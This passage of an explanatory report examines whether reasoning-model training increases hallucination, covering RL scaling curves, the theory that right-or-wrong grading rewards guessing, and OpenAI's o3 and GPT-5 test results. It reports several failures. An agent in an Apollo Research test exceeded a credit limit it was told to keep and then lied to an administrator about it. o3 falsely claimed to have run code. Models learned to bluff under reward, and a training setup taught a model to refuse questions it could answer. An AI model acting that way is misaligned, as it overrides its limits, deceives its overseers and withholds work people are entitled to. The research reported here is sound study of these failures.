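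Dario Amodei made this point in a January 2025 essay, which Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* quotes. He wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on the reinforcement-learning stage was enough for huge gains, and that companies were hurrying to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

### How far reinforcement learning scales

In May 2025, Epoch AI analyzed how long reasoning training could keep growing quickly. An OpenAI chart indicated that o3, which appeared four months after o1, had used ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI took this to mean compute for reasoning training alone. If developers kept multiplying reasoning training by ten every few months, it would soon take as much compute as the largest training runs. Its growth would then have to slow to that of overall training compute, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI thought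 this could happen within a year or so.

The forecast depended on how much compute reasoning training already used, which few developers had disclosed. Epoch AI used an estimate of about $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning, or 20% of the cost of pre-training. DeepSeek's own figures turned out to be several times lower, which would leave more room for growth. Epoch AI also warned that developers might run out of suitable problems, that the training might not improve performance in fields beyond mathematics and code, and that the experiments needed to find a good method could cost far more than the final training run.

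None of this shows what a developer gets for the extra compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, investigated this with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the share of attempts that were right on 1,000 similar problems kept out of training. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

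$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

- *R*_C is the share of correct attempts after training with compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the share at the start.
- *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches.
- *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- *B* controls how steep the curve is.

With *B* = 2, about the value they found for their own recipe in one set of experiments, a model has made 50% of its eventual gain at *C*_mid. It reaches 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. Another tenfold increase after that would add almost nothing. Returns diminish much faster than on the logarithmic line, where every tenfold increase adds the same gain.

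In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. The ceiling for their recipe was about 61%, and recipes from other developers levelled off lower.

But the ceiling applies to one model, one recipe and one set of problems. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer chains of thought also raised it, though early progress was slower. Because the training set had only about 53,000 problems, training with more compute meant repeating the same ones. With a steady supply of new problems, performance might level off later or at a higher ceiling.

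Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the straight line and the S-curve. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps, fitted both formulas to its scores, and then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, because the middle of an S-curve looks straight on a logarithmic axis, and separated only later. A run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

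OpenAI's straight lines for o1 are therefore compatible with a ceiling beyond the right edge of the chart, but they don't show where it is. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) also had runs too short to pin down a plateau, so they studied only the part of the curve before it.

The training loop gives one reason to expect gains to level off. The model learns from a group of attempts at a problem only if some succeed and others fail. As it improves, it solves more of its training problems on every attempt and stops learning from them. It also learns nothing from problems far beyond its ability. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) offers a more formal explanation, using a simplified mathematical model of the training in which the plateau is where the process settles.

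There is much less evidence about the largest commercial models. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, so their curves may be a poor guide to how much added compute improves performance now. It also argues that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, letting it do so is often more efficient than training it further. More training can still enable a model to solve tasks that it could not have solved with any amount of thinking.

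These curves are of limited use for understanding hallucination because they mostly track accuracy on problems with checkable answers. That accuracy could level off while further training still changes how readily a model answers questions about facts it doesn't know.

### What the base model contributes

Reinforcement learning can only reward attempts the model makes, so if a base model never solves a problem, there is no correct attempt to reward. DeepSeek ran into this limit in its first experiments, where models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME and started to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The company saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

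Even a small model can evidently benefit if its earlier training suits the task. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, and the resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version.

Other experiments found that a better base model makes reinforcement learning more productive. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model overtook the final performance of their 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Shen and colleagues tested models on chess and found that a model's pre-training loss predicted how well it played after reinforcement learning, and that models pre-trained on more tokens gained more from reinforcement learning.

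Some researchers go further and argue that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to do what it could already do occasionally. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the main evidence, from Yue and colleagues (2025), who counted a problem as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeded. Trained models did better than their base models with few attempts per problem, but the base models often caught up with many attempts, because they could already find the solutions, though rarely on the first try.

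Cheng and colleagues found more mixed results. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen3 solved more AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the base model, though more attempts might have produced it. Their theory shows that reweighting existing strategies can produce both patterns without creating any new ones.

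If this account is broadly right, reasoning training on mathematics and code should add few facts to a model's memory. But it could still change how well the model retrieves the facts it has, and what the model does when it lacks the fact it needs.

### Whether the slowdown caused the shift

The popular explanation for the turn to reasoning is that pre-training had run into trouble and laboratories needed something else to scale. At first glance, the timing fits. Reports about OpenAI's disappointing Orion model appeared in November 2024, between the release of o1-preview in September and the announcement of o3 in December. Ilya Sutskever also said that the industry had to find the right thing to scale.

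Later reports show how far priorities moved toward reinforcement learning. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) described laboratories as "laser focused" on scaling compute for it. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, February 2026) reported that Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, was doing most of its work on reinforcement learning. Kantrowitz took this as a sign that traditional training had reached some limits.

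That inference is weak. Scale AI's orders show only what laboratories buy from a data supplier, and laboratories can collect much of their pre-training text from the web themselves. Kourabi and Patel also wrote that developers were still improving pre-training. A laboratory might move money into reinforcement learning because it had become a better investment, even if pre-training had not got worse.

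The order of events is a bigger problem for the popular explanation. OpenAI finished Orion's first round of training in September 2024, the same month it released o1-preview, so disappointment with Orion cannot have started the o1 project. Epoch AI says the company had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023. DeepSeek ran its experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B before o1 came out. The idea was older still. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories.

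Worry about pre-training could still have encouraged the early work, since Villalobos and colleagues had forecast as early as 2022 that developers would run out of human-written text. But laboratories would have had good reason to pursue reasoning even with unlimited text, because it produced large gains for little money. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's advantage over GPT-4o to a new training method rather than a large increase in training compute.

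On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This suggests that reasoning was the better investment, but it doesn't settle the question, because the gap would also have widened if developers put their best people and most of their compute into reasoning models. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates the acceleration on the index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, so the timing only roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, and something else may have contributed.

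Because reasoning training depends on the base model, it is misleading to think of it as a replacement for pre-training. If a better base model makes each hour of reinforcement learning more productive, success with reasoning makes pre-training more valuable. Consistent with this, Google later kept enlarging its pre-training runs while building reasoning models.

The slowdown probably affected how quickly laboratories moved their money more than whether they pursued reasoning at all.

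## The theoretical argument: when training rewards guessing

A prominent explanation of hallucination is that it starts as ordinary statistical error, which grading then encourages. Four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, set this out in September 2025 in the paper behind OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pre-training leaves a model prone to errors on facts that are rare in its data, and that right-or-wrong grading gives no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. The argument covers language models in general, so applying it to reasoning training requires a further inference.

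### Why pre-training produces errors

False statements in the training text cause some hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would make errors even if every statement in the text were true. They prove this by comparing the task of generating true statements with the seemingly easier task of recognising them.

Imagine a yes-or-no test made up of plausible statements. Half are valid statements from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |*E*| possible errors, the model counts as answering "valid" when it gives a statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, and "invalid" otherwise. The theorem links its mistakes on this test to the errors it generates:

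$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- err_test is the model's error rate on the yes-or-no test.
- |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model and the training source give to the statements the model accepts as valid.

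The factor of 2 comes from comparing the two tasks. Each error that the model wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with more than twice that probability, above 1/|*E*|. For true statements that the model wrongly rejects, the proof relies on calibration. A calibrated model gives the statements it rejects about as much total probability as the training source does. The true statements among them can account for little of that total, since each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so most of the total must come from errors.

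Suppose someone's birthday is missing from the training text and the model gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so δ is zero and the model rejects all the dates, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so err_test is 0.5. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is also the chance that a random date is wrong.

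Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model is missing by using an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next item drawn will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, about 20% of further questions drawn in the same way will concern birthdays that the text doesn't contain. A calibrated base model will guess at those and nearly always be wrong. The theorem uses the number of facts seen once to estimate how many others the model has never seen, and doesn't imply that the model forgets the ones it has seen.

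The exact bound subtracts correction terms that shrink as the training set grows. For a perfectly calibrated model and a once-only share of 20%, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million training examples, but only about 8% with one million. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier form of the bound becomes uninformative for a large enough training set unless one adds an assumption about probabilities. Rare facts also don't explain every hallucination. Kalai and colleagues note that models often invent references to books and articles, even though other pages usually mention a publication more than once. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of publications.

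These results apply to base models. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated by the theorem's definition. Later training can make a model say "I don't know" more often, so the theory also has to explain why models often still guess after that training.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

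Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, guessing earns 0.1 points on average. Even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a better expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of scoring, abstaining never gives a model the best expected score, whatever it believes about the right answer.

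"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank an abstention below a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, so they can favour guessing without intending to.

An experiment on SimpleQA shows how much the grading rule can affect a model's answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini the questions without further instructions, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. When they told the same model that abstaining would earn nothing and that it should guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Abstentions fell by about 62 points while correct answers rose by about 6, so roughly one in eleven of the new guesses was right.

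The classic remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If *p* is the chance of being right and *L* is the penalty, an answer has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)L$$

The expected score for answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the grader should set the penalty *L* at *t*/(1 − *t*).

| Required confidence *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 10% confidence | At 60% | At 80% |
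|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3, which the 2025 preprint misprints as 2. A model that is 80% sure should answer, and one that is 60% sure should abstain. AA-Omniscience's net score has a penalty of 1, so it rewards answering above 50% confidence. Kalai and colleagues want graders to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise.

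### From test scores to outcome rewards

An outcome reward has the same form as right-or-wrong grading on a benchmark, but it directly changes the model's parameters, whereas a benchmark influences which model a developer chooses. Suppose a model in DeepSeek's training loop attempts one question 16 times, guessing right once, guessing wrong nine times and abstaining six times. The right guess gets an advantage of +3.87, and each of the other attempts gets −0.26. Training therefore treats a wrong guess the same as an abstention, but only guessing can produce the attempt that it reinforces.

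Let *a* be the share of attempts in which the model answers, and *q* the share of those answers that are right. Answering earns *q* on average and abstaining earns 0, so training pushes *a* upwards whenever *q* is above zero. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical version of this process. Under a right-or-wrong reward, if *a* and *q* both start strictly between 0 and 1, they both approach 1, so abstentions and mistakes eventually become rare.

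For mathematics problems, that is an idealised version of what developers want. Every problem has an answer, the model can learn to work it out, and abstaining is never the best reply. But for a question about an obscure birthday, practice at reasoning can't raise *q* much if the model hasn't memorised the date. Hallucination would rise if the model learned to always answer problems it could solve, then did the same with questions it couldn't. The theory doesn't predict how far this habit would transfer, and a model might learn to treat birthday questions differently from algebra problems.

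If the habit does transfer, more of the same training should have a limited effect. The loop can discourage abstention only when a group contains both answers and abstentions, and such groups become rare as *a* approaches 1. The wrong-answer share should therefore rise as abstentions disappear and then level off. OpenAI's o4-mini abstained on only about 1% of SimpleQA questions in the company's own test, so more of this training could remove very few further abstentions there.

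If this argument is right, accuracy on closed-book tests should rise slightly, because a few of the new guesses will be right. Outcome rewards can also leave existing errors uncorrected. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) points out that a model can settle on a confident wrong answer that earns zero every time, which gives training no signal to change it.

It is uncertain how well this argument describes commercial models. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) notes that the leading developers have not documented their reward functions. A developer that rewarded abstentions, or trained on questions with no answer, would give its model different incentives.

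### When models learn to bluff

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested whether models learn the behaviour such rewards favour. In one task, a small model judged whether a program was correct. Calling it correct always earned a reward of *b*, because the reward function did not check that verdict. Calling it buggy earned *r*, but only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. If the model could find such an input for a buggy program with probability *p*, honestly calling the program buggy earned *pr* on average, while bluffing that it was correct earned *b*.

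They also used a logic task with the same structure and a grade-school math test that gave a fixed credit for "I don't know". The model never ended up abandoning the checked answer in runs where that answer initially earned more reward on average. An ordinary outcome reward gives no credit for abstaining, so answering always has the advantage.

Near the break-even point, the result also depended on how quickly the model improved. In four runs of the logic task, the average reward for honesty started 5% below that for bluffing. All four models drifted towards bluffing and then recovered, ending 68–85% honest, because their success rate rose before bluffing took over. Control runs rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. Improving at the task therefore did not increase the reward for honesty, and all of these models collapsed into bluffing.

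After one such collapse, Bottman and Oblomkov could still read the right verdict from the model's internal activity, using a simple classifier they had fitted before the training. Training had changed the model's answers without erasing the information behind them. If reasoning training affects abstention the same way, a different reward or a clear instruction might restore abstention.

### How thinking could reduce false answers

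Reasoning can also make answers more accurate. The 2025 preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, built on the same base model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Language models find it hard to count letters because a token usually contains several, and writing the letters out removes this difficulty.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) presents a theorem that supports reasoning training. If a correct chain of thought leads to the right answer more often than a flawed one, rewarding right answers will, on average, make correct chains more likely. The assumption is reasonable for mathematics but applies less well to a question about someone's birthday, where there is little to work out. A long chain might still help a model recall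 a fact it would miss in a quick reply, although some researchers object that thinking adds no information the model didn't already have.

Reasoning might also help a model detect when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues had four leading reasoning models answer each SimpleQA question twice, judge whether their two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. Gemini 3 Pro's share of wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, and GPT-5's from about 44% to 14%. Accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, because some of the discarded answers were right. The models could evidently detect much of their uncertainty, even though they had often answered anyway.

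A model could make the same comparison within a single reply, using its chain of thought. But how it responds when uncertain depends on its training. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the best option is to give the most likely answer. The model has a reason to abstain only if a reward or an instruction makes abstaining worthwhile.

More knowledge can make that judgement harder. In an example from OpenAI's article, a model with no knowledge of Māori can answer a question in the language with "I don't know", but a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A model could have the same difficulty when its chain of thought includes partly recalled facts.

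### Objections to the theory

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model can hallucinate even when it knows the relevant facts, because a strong association from pre-training can override them. One of their examples describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers. A model may choose Einstein because it associates him strongly with relativity.

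They built 2,925 such questions about pairs of similar scientists and asked separately about the facts needed to choose between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to think briefly, chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time. In about 61% of those cases, it had answered both factual questions correctly. When the researchers supplied profiles of the two scientists, its error rate fell to 0.17%.

More thinking often helped, but not always:

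| Model | Error rate with little or no thinking | Error rate with more thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.2% |

The large improvements for Claude and DeepSeek are evidence against any general claim that reasoning increases false answers. They don't test the argument about guessing, though, because the models had to pick one of two names, and Hu and colleagues exclude failures to abstain from their study. Their explanation also needs more support. They couldn't inspect the training data, and models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the pair. They conclude that associations with particular awards, roles or fields, rather than fame in general, must be responsible for the errors.

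A second objection is that Kalai and colleagues don't show how much hallucination comes from incentives and how much from lack of knowledge. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate the two with 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some asked for well-known sources, some for obscure ones and some for sources that didn't exist. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. But the increase wasn't concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted the incentive to fabricate would be strongest.

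Explicitly asking for citations also sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models, which fits the argument that training rewards guessing. Naboulsi acknowledges that the models' tendency to follow instructions could also explain this, and calls the case "possibly, but not proven". The study covered general post-training, so even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of reasoning training.

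Others think hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match every computable "ground truth" function on all inputs. The disagreement with Kalai and colleagues is partly about definitions. Abstaining on a question that has an answer counts as hallucination if the term means any departure from the correct output, but not if it means a false statement presented as fact.

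The proposed remedy can also backfire. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a penalty for wrong answers that suits a rational test-taker can teach a model to refuse every question. If the model starts by answering nearly every question and loses points overall, training makes it less likely to answer any question, including those it could answer correctly. Once it rarely answers, it has few successes to learn from, and the usual penalty for drifting from the original model also weakens. The proof covers simplified models, but in an experiment a 1.5-billion-parameter language model stopped answering questions that it could still solve.

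Che and colleagues also found that the way GRPO rescales scores can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. In a group of 15 abstentions and one answer, the answer gets an advantage of +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 9. When answers are this rare, training favours answering above 50% confidence, even if the developer intended a threshold of 75% or 90%. This makes penalties harder to use but doesn't rule out other rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers.

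### What determines a rise or a fall

The share of questions a model gets wrong is *a*(1 − *q*), where *a* is the share it answers and *q* is the share of those answers that are right. Outcome rewards tend to raise both *a* and *q*, so the result depends on which effect is larger. Model B in the earlier example got 30 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong and abstained on 50. If reasoning training removed all its abstentions, it would have to get more than 80 right to give fewer false answers than before. That might be possible in mathematics, but it is very unlikely on a closed-book test of obscure facts. If a model already answered every question, any gain in accuracy would reduce its false answers.

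The theory therefore gives good reason to expect more hallucination when the model previously abstained, abstaining earns no reward, the training questions nearly always have answers the model can find, and the habit of answering carries over to facts it doesn't know. Changing the reward or the data could reverse the prediction. None of the theorems here shows that reasoning must increase hallucination. The result about pre-training concerns calibrated base models, and the result about guessing applies to any model under right-or-wrong grading, whether or not it reasons before answering.

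## Developers' own test results, from o1 to the models of late 2026

If outcome rewards teach a model to guess, it should abstain less and give more wrong answers when asked about facts it doesn't know. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini allows a rough check, because it gives both accuracy and hallucination rates for three reasoning models. OpenAI's later reports mostly show improvement, but on different tests.

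### What OpenAI reported in April 2025

OpenAI used two tests. SimpleQA is the set of about 4,000 short factual questions described earlier. PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people, and OpenAI hasn't published the questions or said how many there are. The low scores suggest that the models answered without web search.

The first two columns of figures below come from OpenAI. The last two are calculated from them, assuming that both rates are shares of all questions and that every reply is right, wrong or an abstention.

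| Test and model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Implied abstention | Implied error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 0.36 | 0.48 | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 0.20 | 0.79 | 1% | 80% |

The system card doesn't confirm the assumption. It says both tests measure accuracy on "attempted answers", which could mean that OpenAI left out abstentions. If so, each model's accuracy and hallucination rate should add up to 1 on each test, but o1's add up to only 0.63 on PersonQA. OpenAI's later article on hallucination also reports SimpleQA results as shares of all questions.

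OpenAI explained the results by saying that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both right and wrong. It called the effect minor on SimpleQA and more pronounced on PersonQA.

### Why o3 gave more wrong answers about people

o1 attempted about 63 of every 100 PersonQA questions and o3 about 92. The share of attempts that were wrong rose from about 25% to 36%. If o3 had attempted 92 questions at o1's error rate, it would have answered about 23% of all questions wrong. The figure would also have been about 23% if o3 had attempted only 63 questions at its own error rate. Each change alone therefore accounts for about 7 points of the 17-point rise in wrong answers as a share of all questions, and the other 3 come from the two changes acting together.

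The error rate may have risen because o3 attempted more questions than o1, even if it was no worse at those o1 could answer. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If it did as well as o1 on the 63 questions o1 attempted, it got about 41% of the 29 additional ones right. Those were presumably harder, so attempting them would raise the error rate even if o3 did no worse on the rest. Only results for individual questions could show whether o3 also got some wrong that o1 had got right.

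These conclusions also hold if OpenAI's hallucination rate is instead the share of attempted answers that were wrong, with accuracy still a share of all questions. In that case, abstention fell from about 44% to 12%, and the error rate among attempts rose from 16% to 33%. The rise is also unlikely to be due to chance. Even if PersonQA had only 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two hallucination rates would be about 6 points, compared with a rise of 17 points.

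On SimpleQA, o1 abstained on only about 9% of questions, so the abstention rate had less room to fall. o3 abstained on almost none, and per 100 questions it got about 2 more right and 7 more wrong than o1. Its error rate among the questions it attempted was less than 3 points higher than o1's.

Both results fit the theory's prediction that a model that stops abstaining will gain a few right answers and more wrong ones. Whether o3 became less useful depends on how much a mistake matters. With one point for a right answer and one point off for a wrong one, o3 would score slightly lower than o1 on both PersonQA (26 against 31) and SimpleQA (−2 against 3). The size of the increase in errors also depends on which rate is used. On PersonQA, the share of all questions answered wrongly roughly doubled, but the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly rose from about 30% to 80%.

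### Headlines and invented actions

TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported on 18 April that o3's hallucination rate on PersonQA was about twice that of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. It gave a rate of 14.8% for o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had released in January. Because o3-mini was also small, a lack of knowledge can't fully explain o4-mini's 48%, which OpenAI had attributed to smaller models knowing less and so hallucinating more. A small model can keep its share of wrong answers low by declining to answer.

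Willison wondered whether a change from 0.16 to 0.33 on one internal test, PersonQA, was interesting enough to justify dozens of headlines. The passage he quoted from the system card on 21 April covers only that test. The version of the card that includes SimpleQA results adds that the effect on SimpleQA "appears minor". The early headlines therefore relied on PersonQA, which showed the larger effect and which outsiders couldn't inspect.

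In May, *The New York Times* reported that newer reasoning systems from several companies were making more errors, and presented the results as part of that trend. OpenAI told the newspaper that hallucination was not inherently more common in reasoning models, and that the company was working to reduce the higher rates in o3 and o4-mini. The system card doesn't settle the disagreement, because all three models in its table are reasoning models.

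Transluce, the nonprofit laboratory that recorded o3's claim about a MacBook Pro, studied a different failure, in which models claimed to have run code when they couldn't. It tested a pre-release version of o3 that had no tool for running code and found that the model often made such claims. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number. o3 gave a number that wasn't prime, said it had tested the number with a program and, when challenged, blamed a copying mistake. Transluce found similar claims from o1 and o3-mini, and fewer from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models.

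Transluce suggested several causes. Some apply to language models in general, such as a tendency to go along with a user's assumption that the model can run code. Others are specific to reasoning models. Rewarding only the final answer may encourage guessing, and a model trained with tools may behave as if it has them when it doesn't. OpenAI also removed o3's chain of thought from the conversation after each reply. If a user then asked how o3 had reached its answer, the model no longer had access to its reasoning and might make up an explanation.

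Neil Chowdhury, a Transluce researcher who had worked at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the reinforcement learning used for these models might amplify problems that ordinary post-training usually reduces. Transluce offered all of these explanations as hypotheses. The one about the missing chain of thought would be the easiest to test, by leaving the reasoning in the conversation and asking the same questions.

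The system card also describes a different kind of false report. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave an AI agent a job that needed more than its 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The agent raised the limit to 500. When an administrator asked about the unusual usage, it said it had stayed within the original limit and invented another explanation. This is some evidence of concealment, so "deception", as Yu and colleagues use the word, seems a better description than hallucination.

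### Reasoning models with fewer wrong answers

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did better than GPT-4o, the company's main conventional model. GPT-4o got 38% of questions right and 61% wrong, according to Wei and colleagues. By OpenAI's figures, o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong. It also abstained more often, on about 9% of questions compared with 1%. The share of wrong answers therefore fell from GPT-4o to o1, then rose to 51% with o3, still below GPT-4o's 61%.

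GPT-4.5, the very large model that OpenAI released without reasoning training, did better still. At launch, OpenAI reported that it got 62.5% of SimpleQA questions right and 37.1% wrong. GPT-4.5 almost never abstained, so the drop in wrong answers compared with o1 came from more correct answers. This is evidence that a larger base model can reduce hallucination, although the two models were also trained differently in many ways.

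DeepSeek's results for R1 are harder to interpret because the company reported only the share of correct answers. R1 got 30.1% of SimpleQA questions right, compared with 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3, the conventional model built on the same base. The share of wrong answers could have fallen by five points, or risen if V3 had abstained more often than R1. On a Chinese version of the test, R1 scored lower than V3, which DeepSeek said was mainly because safety training had made R1 refuse some questions.

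OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini is the clearest example of a reasoning model that learned to abstain. In the OpenAI figures given earlier, it abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 1% for o4-mini, yet its accuracy was only 2 points lower. If the two models had roughly the same factual knowledge, o4-mini guessed on about 51 questions per 100 that the newer model left unanswered, and got only about 2 of them right.

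If gpt-5-thinking-mini had abstained at random, it would have lost about half of its correct answers. It must therefore have been fairly good at identifying questions it would get wrong, and a model can have that ability without o4-mini's tendency to guess. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was still unreliable, giving wrong answers to about 54% of the questions it attempted.

### New tests for GPT-5 and its successors

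A month after the o3 results, OpenAI set up a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to update it periodically, as Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported. It has kept publishing results, but has changed the tests so often that the results don't form a consistent series.

In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said it had made "significant advances in reducing hallucinations". One set of tests used LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about concepts and objects, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. OpenAI reported that o3, o4-mini and GPT-5's reasoning models had average hallucination rates between 0.6% and 5.7% when they could browse the web. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said gpt-5-thinking's rate was about a sixth of o3's.

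These percentages measure something different from o3's far higher 51% on SimpleQA. They are the share of individual claims that are wrong in long answers, which contain many claims, most of them easy. With web search, a model can also look up a fact it hasn't memorised. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had significantly fewer hallucinations "especially when reasoning", the opposite of what the headlines about o3 had led readers to expect.

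Not every later release improved on the one before it. Aigazine, a technology site, reported figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2. The figures came from thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

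The rate per response is higher because a response counts as containing an error if even one of its claims is wrong. If each response made ten claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, nearly 10% of responses would contain an error.

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, though the increase in errors was much smaller than the one from o1 to o3. Aigazine described GPT-5.2's improvement as roughly 30 to 40 percent. Its share of responses with a major error was 34% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 21% lower than GPT-5's, so part of the improvement reversed the increase in GPT-5.1.

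### GPT-6 Astra and conversations that users flagged

The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a single test, which uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any error in its response and how often it repeated the flagged one. It said Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave the results only as charts. The improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings, which suggests it didn't come simply from letting the model think longer.

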